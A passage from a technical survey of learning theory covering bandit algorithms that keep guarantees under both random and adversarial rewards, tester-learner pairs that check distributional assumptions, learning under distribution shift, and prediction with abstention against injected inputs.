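Suppose exploration ends after τ = 1,000 rounds with arm 1 ahead by 0.12. SAO then plays arm 2 with probability 0.05 at round 10,000, and about 3,450 times in total between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000. Since 0.12 corresponds to 24C/√τ, the lead has to stay between 0.04 and 0.20, and arm 2's two estimates may differ by at most 0.03. The limit for arm 1's estimates also starts at 0.03, but it shrinks to about 0.001 by round 1,000,000 because SAO has played that arm so often by then.

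Now suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.52, while arm 2 gives 0.40 during exploration and 0.60 afterward. Apart from sampling noise, arm 1's lead shrinks to 0.04 at about round 1,667, and SAO switches to Exp3.P. The switch comes before arm 2 would have overtaken arm 1 in total reward, at round 2,500.

### Why so few samples are enough

The conditions have to be strict enough that an adversary who satisfies them can't do much damage, but loose enough that random rewards satisfy them even though SAO rarely plays arm 2. Bubeck and Slivkins call it surprising that one set of conditions can do both.

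While the conditions hold, arm 1 has the higher total reward, so the regret is the reward SAO has lost compared with always playing arm 1. When SAO plays arm 1, its average loss is at most of order C/√t because the two estimates agree, so the total over at most t plays is at most of order C√t. When it plays arm 2, its average loss is of order C/√τ, because arm 1's lead has an upper limit and arm 2's estimates agree. SAO plays arm 2 at most about τ ln n times, which adds a loss of order C√τ ln n. Both totals are at most √n times powers of ln n, and Exp3.P adds a similar amount after a switch.

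With random rewards, resampling at the rate τ/(2t) keeps the typical error in arm 2's weighted average at about 1/√τ or less, however long the run, so the estimate stays about as accurate as it was when exploration ended. At that point, the true gap is very likely to be between 16C/√τ and 32C/√τ, and the two weighted averages together are off by at most 8C/√τ. The measured lead therefore stays between 8C/√τ and 40C/√τ, which are the limits in the table.

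For K arms, SAO explores and exploits at the same time, dropping arms one by one and resampling each of them afterwards. Bubeck and Slivkins proved that its expected regret is at most of order

K log K × log² n / Δ with random rewards, where Δ is the smallest gap, and

log K × log^(3/2) n × √(nK) with adversarial rewards.

The betting test on Laplace's rule bounded false alarms but not missed failures, while SAO bounds the reward lost to both. SAO can miss many patterns, such as an arm whose reward alternates between 1 and 0, but if a sequence passes its checks, its total reward can't fall far below that of the best single arm. It could still fall far below that of a learner that detected the alternation.

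With C = 12 ln n, exploration can't realistically end in a run of fewer than about 24 million rounds, even if one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The example with τ = 1,000 has the right proportions, but the thresholds in the proof are much wider. Bubeck and Slivkins called SAO a theoretical proof of concept.

### What it costs to keep both guarantees

SAO's regret with random rewards grows like log² n, whereas UCB1's grows like log n. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, proved that this difference is unavoidable for any learner that also keeps its regret to order √n against an adversary with high probability. Suppose a learner's regret on random two-armed problems with a gap of 1/8 is at most a constant times (log n)^β for some β below 2. Then for any α below 1, any positive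 ε and large enough n, some fixed sequence of rewards gives the learner regret of order n^α with probability of order n^(−ε).

The proof uses one arm whose reward is always 1/2 and another whose reward is 1 with probability 3/8 and otherwise 0. It divides the run into phases, each three times as long as the one before, so there are on the order of log n phases. A learner with low regret rarely plays the worse arm, so in at least one phase it plays that arm only about (log n)^(β−1) times. From the start of that phase, the adversary raises the arm's probability of a reward to 5/8. With so few plays, the learner has a fair chance of missing the change until the phase ends. If β = 1, for instance, the number of plays in that phase stays below a fixed limit as n grows, so the chance of missing the change doesn't shrink. The phase is also longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the learner's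 earlier gains don't make up for the loss.

Auer and Chiang also got around their own result by weakening the adversarial guarantee to one on pseudo-regret, which averages the learner's reward over its random choices before comparing it with that of the best single arm. When rewards change, a learner that detects the change in time can earn more than any one arm would have. Its regret is then negative, and such runs can offset others with large regret. Their algorithm, SAPO, achieves pseudo-regret of order log n with random rewards and √(n log n) with adversarial ones.

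SAPO explores too little for any single test of an arm to be reliable. Each test has a fixed chance of a false alarm and of a missed failure. These tests trigger a switch to Exp3.P only after about log n of them have come out positive, which reduces the chance of a mistaken switch to order 1/n. The delay adds some regret when the rewards aren't random, and the proof has to account for it.

A guarantee on pseudo-regret allows rare runs with very large losses, so it offers limited reassurance for a system that is supposed to fail mildly. The cancelling also depends on how the adversary behaves. An adaptive adversary, who sees the learner's past choices, can return the improved arm to its old level as soon as the learner starts playing it. Auer and Chiang used this strategy to show that the learner's expected regret can be nearly proportional to n.

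*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) uses a similar trick with two arms. Static regret compares the learner with the best single arm, and dynamic regret compares it with the best arm in each round. If an adaptive adversary can switch the losses up to S times, a learner with dynamic regret of order √(Sn) must also have static regret of that order. With 16 switches, that is four times the usual √n.

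### One update rule and no test

Tsallis-INF gets both pseudo-regret guarantees without testing anything. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, state it in terms of losses, where a loss is 1 minus a reward. The algorithm estimates losses in the same way that Exp3 estimates rewards. If L is an arm's estimated total loss so far, it plays that arm in round t with probability

t / (L − x)²,

where x is the number below all the estimated totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the worse arm is behind by about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the learner plays it 0.8 percent of the time. After a million rounds it is behind by 100,000, and its share is 0.01 percent.

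These shares are close to 1/(Δ²t). SAO's resampling rate τ/(2t) has the same form, since τ is proportional to 1/Δ² apart from logarithmic factors. Tsallis-INF reaches this rate without estimating the gap or identifying the best arm. If the rarely played arm improves, the difference in estimated losses narrows and that arm's share rises again.

Sébastien Bubeck gives a short version of the proof in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019). Take two arms, and let w be the probability of playing the worse one in round t. For some constant c, and for any rewards,

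regret ≤ c × sum over rounds of √(w/t).

Since w is at most 1, the sum is at most 2√n, which gives the adversarial guarantee. With random rewards, the regret is also exactly Δ times the sum of w. For each round,

c√(w/t) ≤ ½Δw + c²/(2Δt).

Adding this up over all rounds shows that the regret is at most half of itself plus about c² ln n / (2Δ), so it is at most about c² ln n / Δ. The bound shrinks when the learner seldom plays the worse arm, which is why the same analysis gives √n in one case and log n in the other.

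Bubeck and Jean-Yves Audibert had proposed essentially this rule in 2009 to remove a logarithmic factor from the adversarial bound. Bubeck was surprised that it also does so well with random rewards, because it doesn't use averages and sampling error the way UCB1 does.

For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bounds are:

| Algorithm | Random rewards | Adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|
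| UCB1 | 1,106 | can exceed 500,000 |
| Exp3 | 3,097 | 3,097 |
| Tsallis-INF | 747 | 5,658 |

These are upper limits, so they don't rank the algorithms by typical performance. The figures for Tsallis-INF are for pseudo-regret. Auer and Chiang's lower bound applies to Tsallis-INF, as it does to any learner with regret of order log n. Zimmert and Seldin's proof for random rewards requires a single best arm, though having several arms tied for best did not hurt performance in their experiments.

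They also tested the algorithms on up to ten million rounds. With random rewards, the best performer was Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. A version of Tsallis-INF with less noisy estimates was close behind. In another experiment, one arm was always better by the same amount, but both arms' losses rose and fell together in longer and longer phases. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had nearly linear regret, while Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected.

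Plain averages can explain UCB1's failure. Suppose the better arm has a loss of 0.9 in one phase and 0 in the next, while the worse arm has losses of 1 and 0.1. If the learner plays the better arm 900 times and the worse one 100 times in the first phase, then each arm 100 times in the second, the better arm's average loss is 0.81 and the worse arm's is 0.55. The worse arm looks better because half of its plays came from the easy phase, compared with a tenth of the better arm's. SAO compares plain and weighted averages to detect this kind of mismatch.

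Later work has made the approach easier to apply. Follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithms add random noise to the estimated losses and play the arm with the lowest result, so they don't have to solve for probabilities. Zhan, Xin and colleagues proved in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader Approaches Best-of-Both-Worlds* (2025) that such a method nearly achieves both guarantees when the learner picks several arms at once. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) uses a method of this type when tuning NCCL, Nvidia's software for moving data between graphics processors.

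### Rewards that are random most of the time

Real data may be random except for a few bad stretches. Bubeck and Slivkins named this case as a natural next step. SAO handles it poorly because a burst of bad data just long enough to violate one condition switches it to Exp3.P for the rest of the run, even if all later rewards are random. SAO also has to know n in advance, because its thresholds depend on n.

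Tsallis-INF needs neither a switch nor a known n, and its guarantee worsens gradually. Let B be the total corruption, found by taking the largest change an adversary makes to any arm's loss in each round and adding these up. In the example with two arms, the bounds are:

| Total corruption B | Bound on pseudo-regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 747 |
| 100 | 947 |
| 1,000 | 2,402 |
| 5,700 or more | about 5,650 |

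At worst, corruption in about 0.6 percent of rounds eliminates the benefit of random rewards, but corruption beyond that doesn't raise the bound.

These figures apply when the corrupted losses are real. If an adversary only falsifies what the learner sees, regret measured in true rewards can be higher by an amount of order B, according to *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025). No algorithm can avoid an increase of this order. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) points out that some robust algorithms have regret of order log² n even when there is no corruption, and gives one that avoids this extra regret.

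Zimmert and Seldin left open a harder case, in which an adversary may alter a constant share of all observations, enough to halve the gaps but not to close them. An older algorithm, Exp3++, has regret that grows only like a power of log n in this case. Zimmert and Seldin had published a proof for Tsallis-INF in the same case but found it was wrong.

Adapting smoothly is better when the only aim is a high total reward, because a temporary problem has only a temporary effect. But SAO's adversarial guarantee holds with high probability, which makes unlikely the rare disasters that pseudo-regret can hide. SAO also raises an alarm when the rewards stop looking random, whereas Tsallis-INF gives no signal that could trigger a fallback such as stopping or calling a person.

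Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*, combine the two approaches in a general method for turning worst-case algorithms into ones with both guarantees. It works in epochs:

1. Choose a random action as the candidate for the best one.
2. In each round, a small bandit algorithm either plays the candidate or lets the worst-case algorithm choose among the other actions.
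3. Start a new epoch if some other action has accounted for at least half the plays and the current epoch is at least twice as long as the previous one. That action becomes the new candidate.

Unlike SAO's switch, a change of candidate is reversible. Because epochs at least double in length, a run of a million rounds has at most about twenty epochs. The method settles on the best action if the rewards are random, with regret that grows like log n, and otherwise relies on the worst-case algorithm to limit regret. That algorithm must still work when it gets feedback in only some rounds, and Dann and colleagues show that several standard ones do. Their results include linear bandits, where an action's reward is a linear function of d known features, and small reinforcement-learning problems.

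Some newer guarantees require knowledge the learner may not have. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers linear bandits in which an adversary sets the rewards and may corrupt each one after seeing the learner's choice. The extra regret grows in proportion to dB, the best possible rate, but the learner needs to know the corruption limit B beforehand.

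### When only the final answer counts

In best-arm identification, the learner tries out arms for n rounds and then names the one it thinks is best. It is judged only on its probability of naming the wrong arm, not on the rewards it collects during the trial. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner must give up some accuracy to be robust. A 2026 version of the paper adds proofs of the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

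Against an adversary, the learner can hardly do better than to play all arms equally often, in random order. Its probability of error is then at most

K × exp(−3n / 28H), where H = K / (smallest gap)².

When rewards are random, a learner can do much better than equal play by dropping bad arms early. Suppose there are ten arms, the runner-up is 0.1 behind the best, and the other eight are 0.5 behind. The measure of difficulty for equal play, H, is 1,000. The corresponding measure for methods that drop arms is the largest k / (gap of the kth-best arm)², which is 200. Equal play therefore needs roughly five times as many rounds.

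An adversary can exploit a learner that drops arms early. In a construction from the paper, the best-looking arm averages a reward of 0.50 in the first half of the trial, and a poor arm averages either 0.38 or 0.40. In the second half, the poor arm gives a reward of 0.11 in every round and all the others give nothing. The poor arm's total reward, divided by the number of rounds in the first half, is then 0.49 or 0.51, so it finishes just behind the leader or just ahead of it. The learner can tell these cases apart only from its first-half plays of the poor arm, and if it dropped the arm early, it has too few of them.

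Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, on some random problems, no learner that is robust to adversaries can match the best error rate for random rewards. They also gave a simple algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of what a robust learner can achieve. Confusing two nearly equal arms adds little regret, because the loss per round is only the gap between them. In best-arm identification, however, naming an arm that finishes 0.01 behind the best is as much an error as naming the worst one.

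## Learning algorithms that test their assumptions about the data

SAO can check its assumption about rewards with little computation, because two running averages agree when rewards are random. Classification algorithms often rely on assumptions about the joint distribution of hundreds or thousands of inputs, which are harder to check. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) asked when such an algorithm can come with a test that shows whether its output is trustworthy.

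They studied agnostic learning, in which the learner sees labelled examples and an adversary may have corrupted an unknown share of the labels. If opt is the lowest error rate of any classifier in the hypothesis class, the learner should output a classifier with an error rate of at most opt + ε. Their main example is the class of halfspaces, which classify points by a flat boundary. With n inputs, a halfspace gives a point the label 1 if

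v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ ≥ θ

and the label −1 otherwise. Nobody knows how to learn halfspaces in this sense, for arbitrary inputs, without taking time exponential in n. The problem is much easier if the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which means independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The best known algorithm then takes time of about n^(1/ε²), leaving out constants and logarithms in the exponent.

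### An assumption that no sample can confirm

*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives a short argument that no finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian. Suppose a new distribution picks points uniformly from a list of 100 million points drawn from a Gaussian. The two distributions are as different as any two can be, since the new one always produces a listed point and the Gaussian almost surely never does. But a sample of 1,000 points from the list contains a repeat only about 0.5 percent of the time, and without repeats it looks exactly like a Gaussian sample. The same argument applies to larger samples if the list is longer.

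An algorithm can in principle test whether binary inputs are uniformly distributed, but the test requires impractically many examples. For strings of 100 bits, it takes on the order of 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion.

Measuring the classifier's error on fresh examples doesn't show whether it is close to the best halfspace either. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the classifier gets 25 percent of fresh examples wrong. The inputs may be Gaussian, with labels so noisy that no halfspace does better than 24 percent, or some halfspace may be nearly perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs aren't Gaussian. Fresh examples are enough if the user knows that some halfspace fits the data perfectly, so the difficulty comes from not knowing opt.

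### What a tester-learner pair guarantees

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's answer is a tester-learner pair, a test and a learner that receive labelled examples from the same unknown distribution and meet two requirements:

- Composability: whatever the distribution, it is unlikely that the test accepts and the learner's error rate exceeds opt + ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the assumed distribution, the test accepts with probability at least 3/4. (Repeating the test can raise this figure.)

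Completeness limits false alarms, and composability limits how often the test accepts data on which the learner does badly. The test may accept data that are far from Gaussian if the learner does well on them, which is why a pair can exist even though nobody can test whether data are Gaussian. A pair is also consistent with Hanneke's theorem that no test recognises every learnable process, because its test must accept data from the assumed distribution but may reject all other data.

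Like the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, this one assumes independent draws from one distribution and is relative to the hypothesis class.

### Comparing moments

A moment is the average of a product of inputs, such as x₁², x₁x₂ or x₁³x₂, and its degree is the number of factors. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's pair for halfspaces works as follows:

1. Reject if too many examples have an extreme value in some input. Otherwise discard those examples.
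2. Compute every moment up to a degree of roughly 1/ε⁴.
3. Reject if any moment is too far from its Gaussian value. For a single input, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 3.
4. If all the moments pass, find the polynomial of slightly lower degree whose values are closest to the labels on average, and classify new points by whether its value is above a cutoff.

A polynomial can't jump from −1 to 1 at the boundary as a halfspace does, and its values may become huge far from the boundary. So it can approximate a halfspace well on average only if few examples lie in any thin slab and few lie very far out. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that matching moments guarantee both conditions in every direction. The regression in step 4 then does nearly as well as the best halfspace, even with corrupted labels.

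The degree has to be high because a distribution can match many of the Gaussian's moments and still be far from Gaussian. Suppose an input takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its moments equal those of a standard Gaussian up to degree 5, even though two-thirds of the examples are at zero. Its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15, so a check up to degree 6 detects the difference. But a similar distribution with 157 values matches the Gaussian up to degree 313 and still puts a tenth of the examples at zero.

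### Checking only what the conclusion needs

The pair's running time is about n^(1/ε⁴). Gollakota and colleagues reduced it to about n^(1/ε²), the same as for learning without a test. They used sandwiching polynomials, which are two polynomials that bound the classifier's output from below and above.

Suppose a classifier f with outputs 0 and 1 always lies between two polynomials, which average 0.49 and 0.51 under the Gaussian. A polynomial's average depends only on the distribution's moments, so any distribution with the same moments gives the same two averages and the same average gap of 0.02. Since f lies between the polynomials, the lower one is within 0.02 of f on average under that distribution too. Polynomial regression then works there for the same reason it works on Gaussian data.

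This argument covers any class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials, including combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces. Gollakota and colleagues also proved the converse, that if approximately matching moments always keep a classifier's average nearly unchanged, the classifier must have sandwiching polynomials with suitably small coefficients. Their test requires the moments of the distribution it is supposed to accept, so it can't be set to accept any reasonable data.

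Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, formalize the underlying idea with a distance based on a fixed family of yes-or-no questions about a data point. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in how often the answer to any one question is yes. If the family contains every possible question, this is the usual strict distance, which is infeasible to test in high dimensions. For a limited family, about d/ε² examples are enough to detect a distance of ε, where d is the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For halfspaces with n inputs, d is n + 1. With 100 binary inputs and ε = 0.1, comparing a sample with the uniform distribution takes on the order of 10,000 examples if only halfspaces matter and 10¹⁷ under the strict distance. Even with the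 smaller sample, computing time can be large.

### When testing costs far more than learning

Some learners rely on an assumption about their inputs that they cannot test efficiently. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved this for learners of two well-studied classes, convex sets and monotone functions of binary inputs. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A monotone function never changes its output from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1.

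| Class | Assumed inputs | Time to learn | Time for any tester-learner pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex sets | Gaussian | about n^√n | at least of order 2ⁿ |
| Monotone functions | uniform bits | about 2^√n | at least of order 2ⁿ |

The entries omit ε, as well as constants and logarithms in the exponents. For monotone functions with n = 100, they give about a thousand steps for learning and 10³⁰ for a pair.

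The proof for convex sets again uses a long list of Gaussian points. A test that samples only a small part of the list can't distinguish it from a Gaussian, so by completeness it must accept. In high dimensions, one can remove a small share of the points so that none of those left lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex set containing them). If the labels mark a random subset of the remaining points, the convex hull of that subset contains none of the other remaining points, so it labels them all correctly. A learner that has seen few of these points can only guess the labels of the rest. The test accepts and opt is close to zero, but the learner is wrong about half the time, which violates composability. The list can be exponentially long in n, so the pair needs exponentially many examples.

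The result is surprising because the standard learners for both classes also use polynomial regression. Convex sets have good polynomial approximations under the Gaussian, but these can fail on another distribution with the same low-degree moments.

Membership queries, which let a learner ask for the label of any point it chooses, can make ordinary learning on uniform inputs much faster. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) shows that they help tester-learner pairs less. If such a pair runs in time t with queries, then some ordinary learner without queries runs in time polynomial in t.

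Their proof turns the pair into a detector of structure in labelled data. The detector answers each of the pair's queries with a coin toss and keeps only the examples whose real labels match the tosses. If the real labels are pure noise, the remaining inputs still have the assumed distribution, so the pair must output a classifier that is wrong about half the time. If some function in the class fits the labels, the pair must either output an accurate classifier or reject, and both outcomes differ from the one for noise. Earlier work had shown how to build a learner from such a detector, and this detector needs no real answers to queries.

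### When the data change after training

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) drops the assumption, made so far, that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the learner will classify. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and the test inputs may come from any distribution. It may reject the whole test set. If it accepts, its error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε, and it must usually accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. This problem is hard even without noise, because the learner has no test labels to check its classifier against.

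One method compares moments again. Another estimates the boundary so precisely that few inputs have uncertain labels. Suppose each input has two Gaussian coordinates, the boundary is a line through the origin, and the training data determine its direction to within 1 degree either way. The region where labels are uncertain then contains 1.1 percent of the Gaussian's probability. If 20 percent of the test inputs fall in that region, the learner rejects the test data. If hardly any do, the training labels determine the labels of the remaining test inputs.

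When there are many input variables and the boundary need not pass through the origin, the second method fails for halfspaces that almost always give the same label, because the training data contain too few examples of the other label to locate the boundary. For these halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that the common label stays common on the test inputs. With Gaussian training inputs and no noise, the combined algorithm takes about n^(log(1/ε)) time, compared with n^(1/ε²) for moment matching alone.

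If the labels are noisy, the achievable error also depends on λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single halfspace achieves. Klivans and colleagues proved that every such learner's guarantee must include a term proportional to λ. To see why, suppose the inputs stay the same after training but every label flips. The test uses only unlabelled inputs, so it can detect a change in the inputs but not in their labels, and it must usually accept. The classifier then gets wrong whatever it used to get right. Every halfspace's two error rates add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the guarantee is empty.

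Rejecting the whole test set is a crude fallback, because a few odd inputs may leave the user with no answers. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a learner that does this into one that rejects individual inputs. When the original learner rejects, it has distinguished the test sample from the training sample, which implies a weak ability to tell which sample a single point came from. The algorithm runs the learner repeatedly on parts of the input space to divide it into three kinds of region: those where the learner accepts, those containing almost only training points, and those containing almost only test points. It declines to classify points in the last kind.

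This conversion works without assumptions about the training inputs. Computer scientists already had evidence that rejecting individual inputs is computationally hard in that setting, even for halfspaces. By the equivalence, rejecting whole test sets is hard too, so efficient algorithms need some assumption about the training data. However, a learner that can request labels for training inputs it chooses, before it sees the test set, can learn halfspaces efficiently and reject individual inputs with no assumption about the training or test distribution.

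### Testing an assumption about noise

In the worst case, an adversary can corrupt labels at will. Massart noise is a milder assumption, under which each label flips independently with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below one half. When inputs are Gaussian and flip probabilities are bounded away from one half, assuming Massart noise reduces the time needed to learn halfspaces from about n^(1/ε²) to a polynomial in n and 1/ε.

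*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this assumption that also runs in polynomial time. If the test accepts, the candidate classifier is close to the best halfspace for the data, whether or not the noise was of the assumed kind. Part of the test checks that any other halfspace disagrees with the candidate about as often as it would on Gaussian inputs, where the share of inputs they disagree on equals the angle between their boundaries divided by 180 degrees. Trying every other halfspace would take exponential time, so the test cuts the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares moments within each strip.

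A user can run the fast method first and, if it rejects, fall back on the slower tester-learner pair that tolerates arbitrary label noise. That pair also requires an assumption about the inputs, so it may reject as well.

Goel and colleagues also found a case in which learning is trivial but certifying the result is hard. If every label is a fair coin toss, all classifiers have an error rate of one half, so any output is optimal. The test would have to accept such data, but also rule out a hidden halfspace that does slightly better than guessing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do that.

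### Abstaining on injected inputs

When a data stream mixes ordinary inputs with hostile ones, a single verdict on the whole stream is of little use. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that can abstain on individual inputs. In each round, either nature draws an input from a fixed distribution or an adversary injects one of its choice. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label, but it is never told whether the input was injected. The correct labels all come from one function in the hypothesis class. Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on natural ones.

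They describe this as an online version of testable learning, with the decision to abstain as the test. Counting abstentions this way makes sense when waiting is harmless. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program comes next. A right guess saves time, a wrong one wastes it, and abstaining leaves the program running at normal speed.

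If the learner has access to the natural distribution, it can measure how much uncertainty remains. In Blanchard and colleagues' method, the learner starts from the functions that fit all the labels so far. For each k up to the VC dimension d, it computes the probability that these functions can label k fresh natural inputs in every possible way. It combines these probabilities into one number, weighting the kth by βᵏ. For each new input, the learner works out what this number would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values would stay large, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that leaves the larger value.

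After a mistake, only the smaller value remains, so the number falls by at least a quarter. It starts below (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, which gives

number of mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

On a natural input, the chance that both values stay large is at most 2/β. With d = 10 and both β and the number of rounds equal to one million, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two natural inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects. The corresponding bounds from Goel and colleagues were about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

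The bounds are much weaker if the learner doesn't know the natural distribution. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d. Both kinds of error grow like T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring factors that depend on d and log T. The guarantee is for adversaries that fix their injections in advance. For the same kind of adversary, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the rate to √(dT), or about 3,200 of each error in the example, ignoring constants. A learner can make fewer mistakes by abstaining more, but they proved that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. For adversaries that react to the learner, they have similar results only for classes with additional structure, such as halfspaces.

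None of these bounds limits how often the learner abstains on injected inputs. If an adversary supplies most of the stream, the learner can abstain on nearly every input without increasing its error.

### A tester that may refuse its input

Before training a linear classifier, a user may want to know whether any halfspace fits the data. A halfspace tester checks this without learning the halfspace. It should accept if the labels come from a halfspace, and reject if every halfspace disagrees with more than a fraction ε of them. The fast testers assume that the inputs are Gaussian and have no guarantee if they aren't.

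In November 2026, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, presented a tester with a third possible output, which they call "Tantrum". It means that the input distribution isn't the expected one. On Gaussian inputs the tester must answer Accept or Reject, and on all other inputs it may refuse, but whenever it does answer it must be right with probability at least 3/4. For n = 1,000,000, the orders of magnitude, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε, are:

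| Kind of tester | Growth with n | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Gaussian inputs for granted, random examples only | √n | 1,000 |
| May refuse, can query chosen points | at most n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| May refuse, random examples only | at least n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Must be right on every distribution | n | 1,000,000 |

The new tester measures a point's distance from the supposed boundary in two ways. One uses a rough estimate of the boundary's direction. The other adds Gaussian noise to the point many times and queries the label each time. If the label stays the same in 84 percent of the trials, a flat boundary would be one unit away. The two distances agree for a halfspace, but they must differ noticeably on average if the labels are far from every halfspace and the inputs pass some further checks. Those checks establish only that the inputs are regular enough for the estimate to be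 reliable, not that they are Gaussian.

The √n bound holds if the variance is exactly 1 in every direction, but Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that a small change in the variance makes it fail. If the inputs are still Gaussian but the variance in each direction can be anything from 1 to 1.01, then for small enough ε, any tester that uses only random examples needs on the order of n^(2/3) of them. This is true even if the tester is told that the inputs have this form and is never allowed to refuse.

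For each pair of examples, the usual √n tester multiplies the two labels by the inner product of the inputs, then averages the results over pairs. With standard Gaussian inputs, halfspaces give the highest possible average for any given balance of labels. Randomly flipping labels near the boundary lowers the average, but a little extra input variance perpendicular to the boundary raises it again, so labels that no halfspace fits can produce the same average as a true halfspace. Detecting that extra variance from the inputs alone would take on the order of n examples.

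These bounds may soon change. Chen and colleagues gave a nearly finished draft to GPT-6 Astra, and they list the improvements it proposed as conjectures. One conjecture is that a tester that chooses each query based on earlier answers needs only about log n queries. Another would raise the lower bound for random examples from n^(2/3) to n, which would remove the advantage over a tester that makes no assumptions.

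*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto et al., 2026) applies the same definition to other properties. For conjunctions, which are rules such as "x₁ and x₅ and not x₈", a tester that may refuse to answer needs on the order of log n random examples, no more than one that assumes uniform inputs. For monotonicity, testers that fix their queries in advance need about √n queries on uniform inputs, but at least 2 to the order n^(1/4) if they must also detect when the inputs aren't uniform. With n = 1,000,000 and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 queries versus about 3 billion, even though the tester need not answer on other inputs.

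### From halfspaces to learners in use

Linear classifiers are common in practice, but the algorithms with the strongest guarantees are far too slow for most real problems. With n = 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, n^(1/ε²) is 10²⁰⁰. Even checking all moments up to degree 4 requires computing 4.6 million averages. The halfspace tester's full bound is n^(2/3)/ε³⁸, which at ε = 0.1 includes a factor of 10³⁸, although its designers didn't try to reduce that exponent.

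Real inputs are also never exactly Gaussian. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the data come from the assumed distribution, so a test whose acceptances are trustworthy may still satisfy the definition while rejecting every real data set. The tests for distribution shift are less prone to this problem because they compare test inputs with training inputs, which may well match. But their efficient versions still assume that the training inputs have some convenient distribution.

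Neural networks are harder still. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient learners of this kind for networks. The running time is polynomial for a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For general networks, the bound includes a factor of 2 to the power k^(3/2) × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With 100 units, three layers and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 40,000 before constants and logarithms. These learners fit polynomials by regression instead of training a network in the usual way, so the certificate doesn't carry over to an already trained network.

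The principle of checking only what the conclusion needs is easier to carry over than the algorithms. For example, the average squared difference between two linear predictors depends on the inputs only through their second moments. If those moments are at most 10 percent larger in every direction on the new data than on the training data, then an average squared difference of at most 0.01 on the training data is at most 0.011 on the new data. With 1,000 input variables, a computer can easily calculate the roughly 500,000 averages this check needs, and the inputs don't have to be Gaussian. The check is useful if a learned predictor is being compared with one that is accurate on both data sets, but unlabelled data can't show whether such a predictor exists.

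## Answering only when all consistent hypotheses agree

The moment tests for halfspaces accept or reject a whole sample. A learner can also check, for each question separately, whether the data so far leave only one possible answer. It keeps every hypothesis in the class that fits all the data, gives an answer if they agree on it, and otherwise outputs "don't know".

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) illustrates the rule with a bar owner who wants to predict which groups of regulars will fight. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight on every visit unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With four regulars, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, there are twelve hypotheses, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker.

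Suppose Ann and Bob are alone in the bar one evening and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be Ann or Bob, and the peacemaker must be Cal or Dee, so four hypotheses remain. They make these predictions about other groups:

| Group in the bar | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cal, Dee | 0 of 4 | no fight |
| Ann, Cal, Dee | 0 of 4 | no fight |
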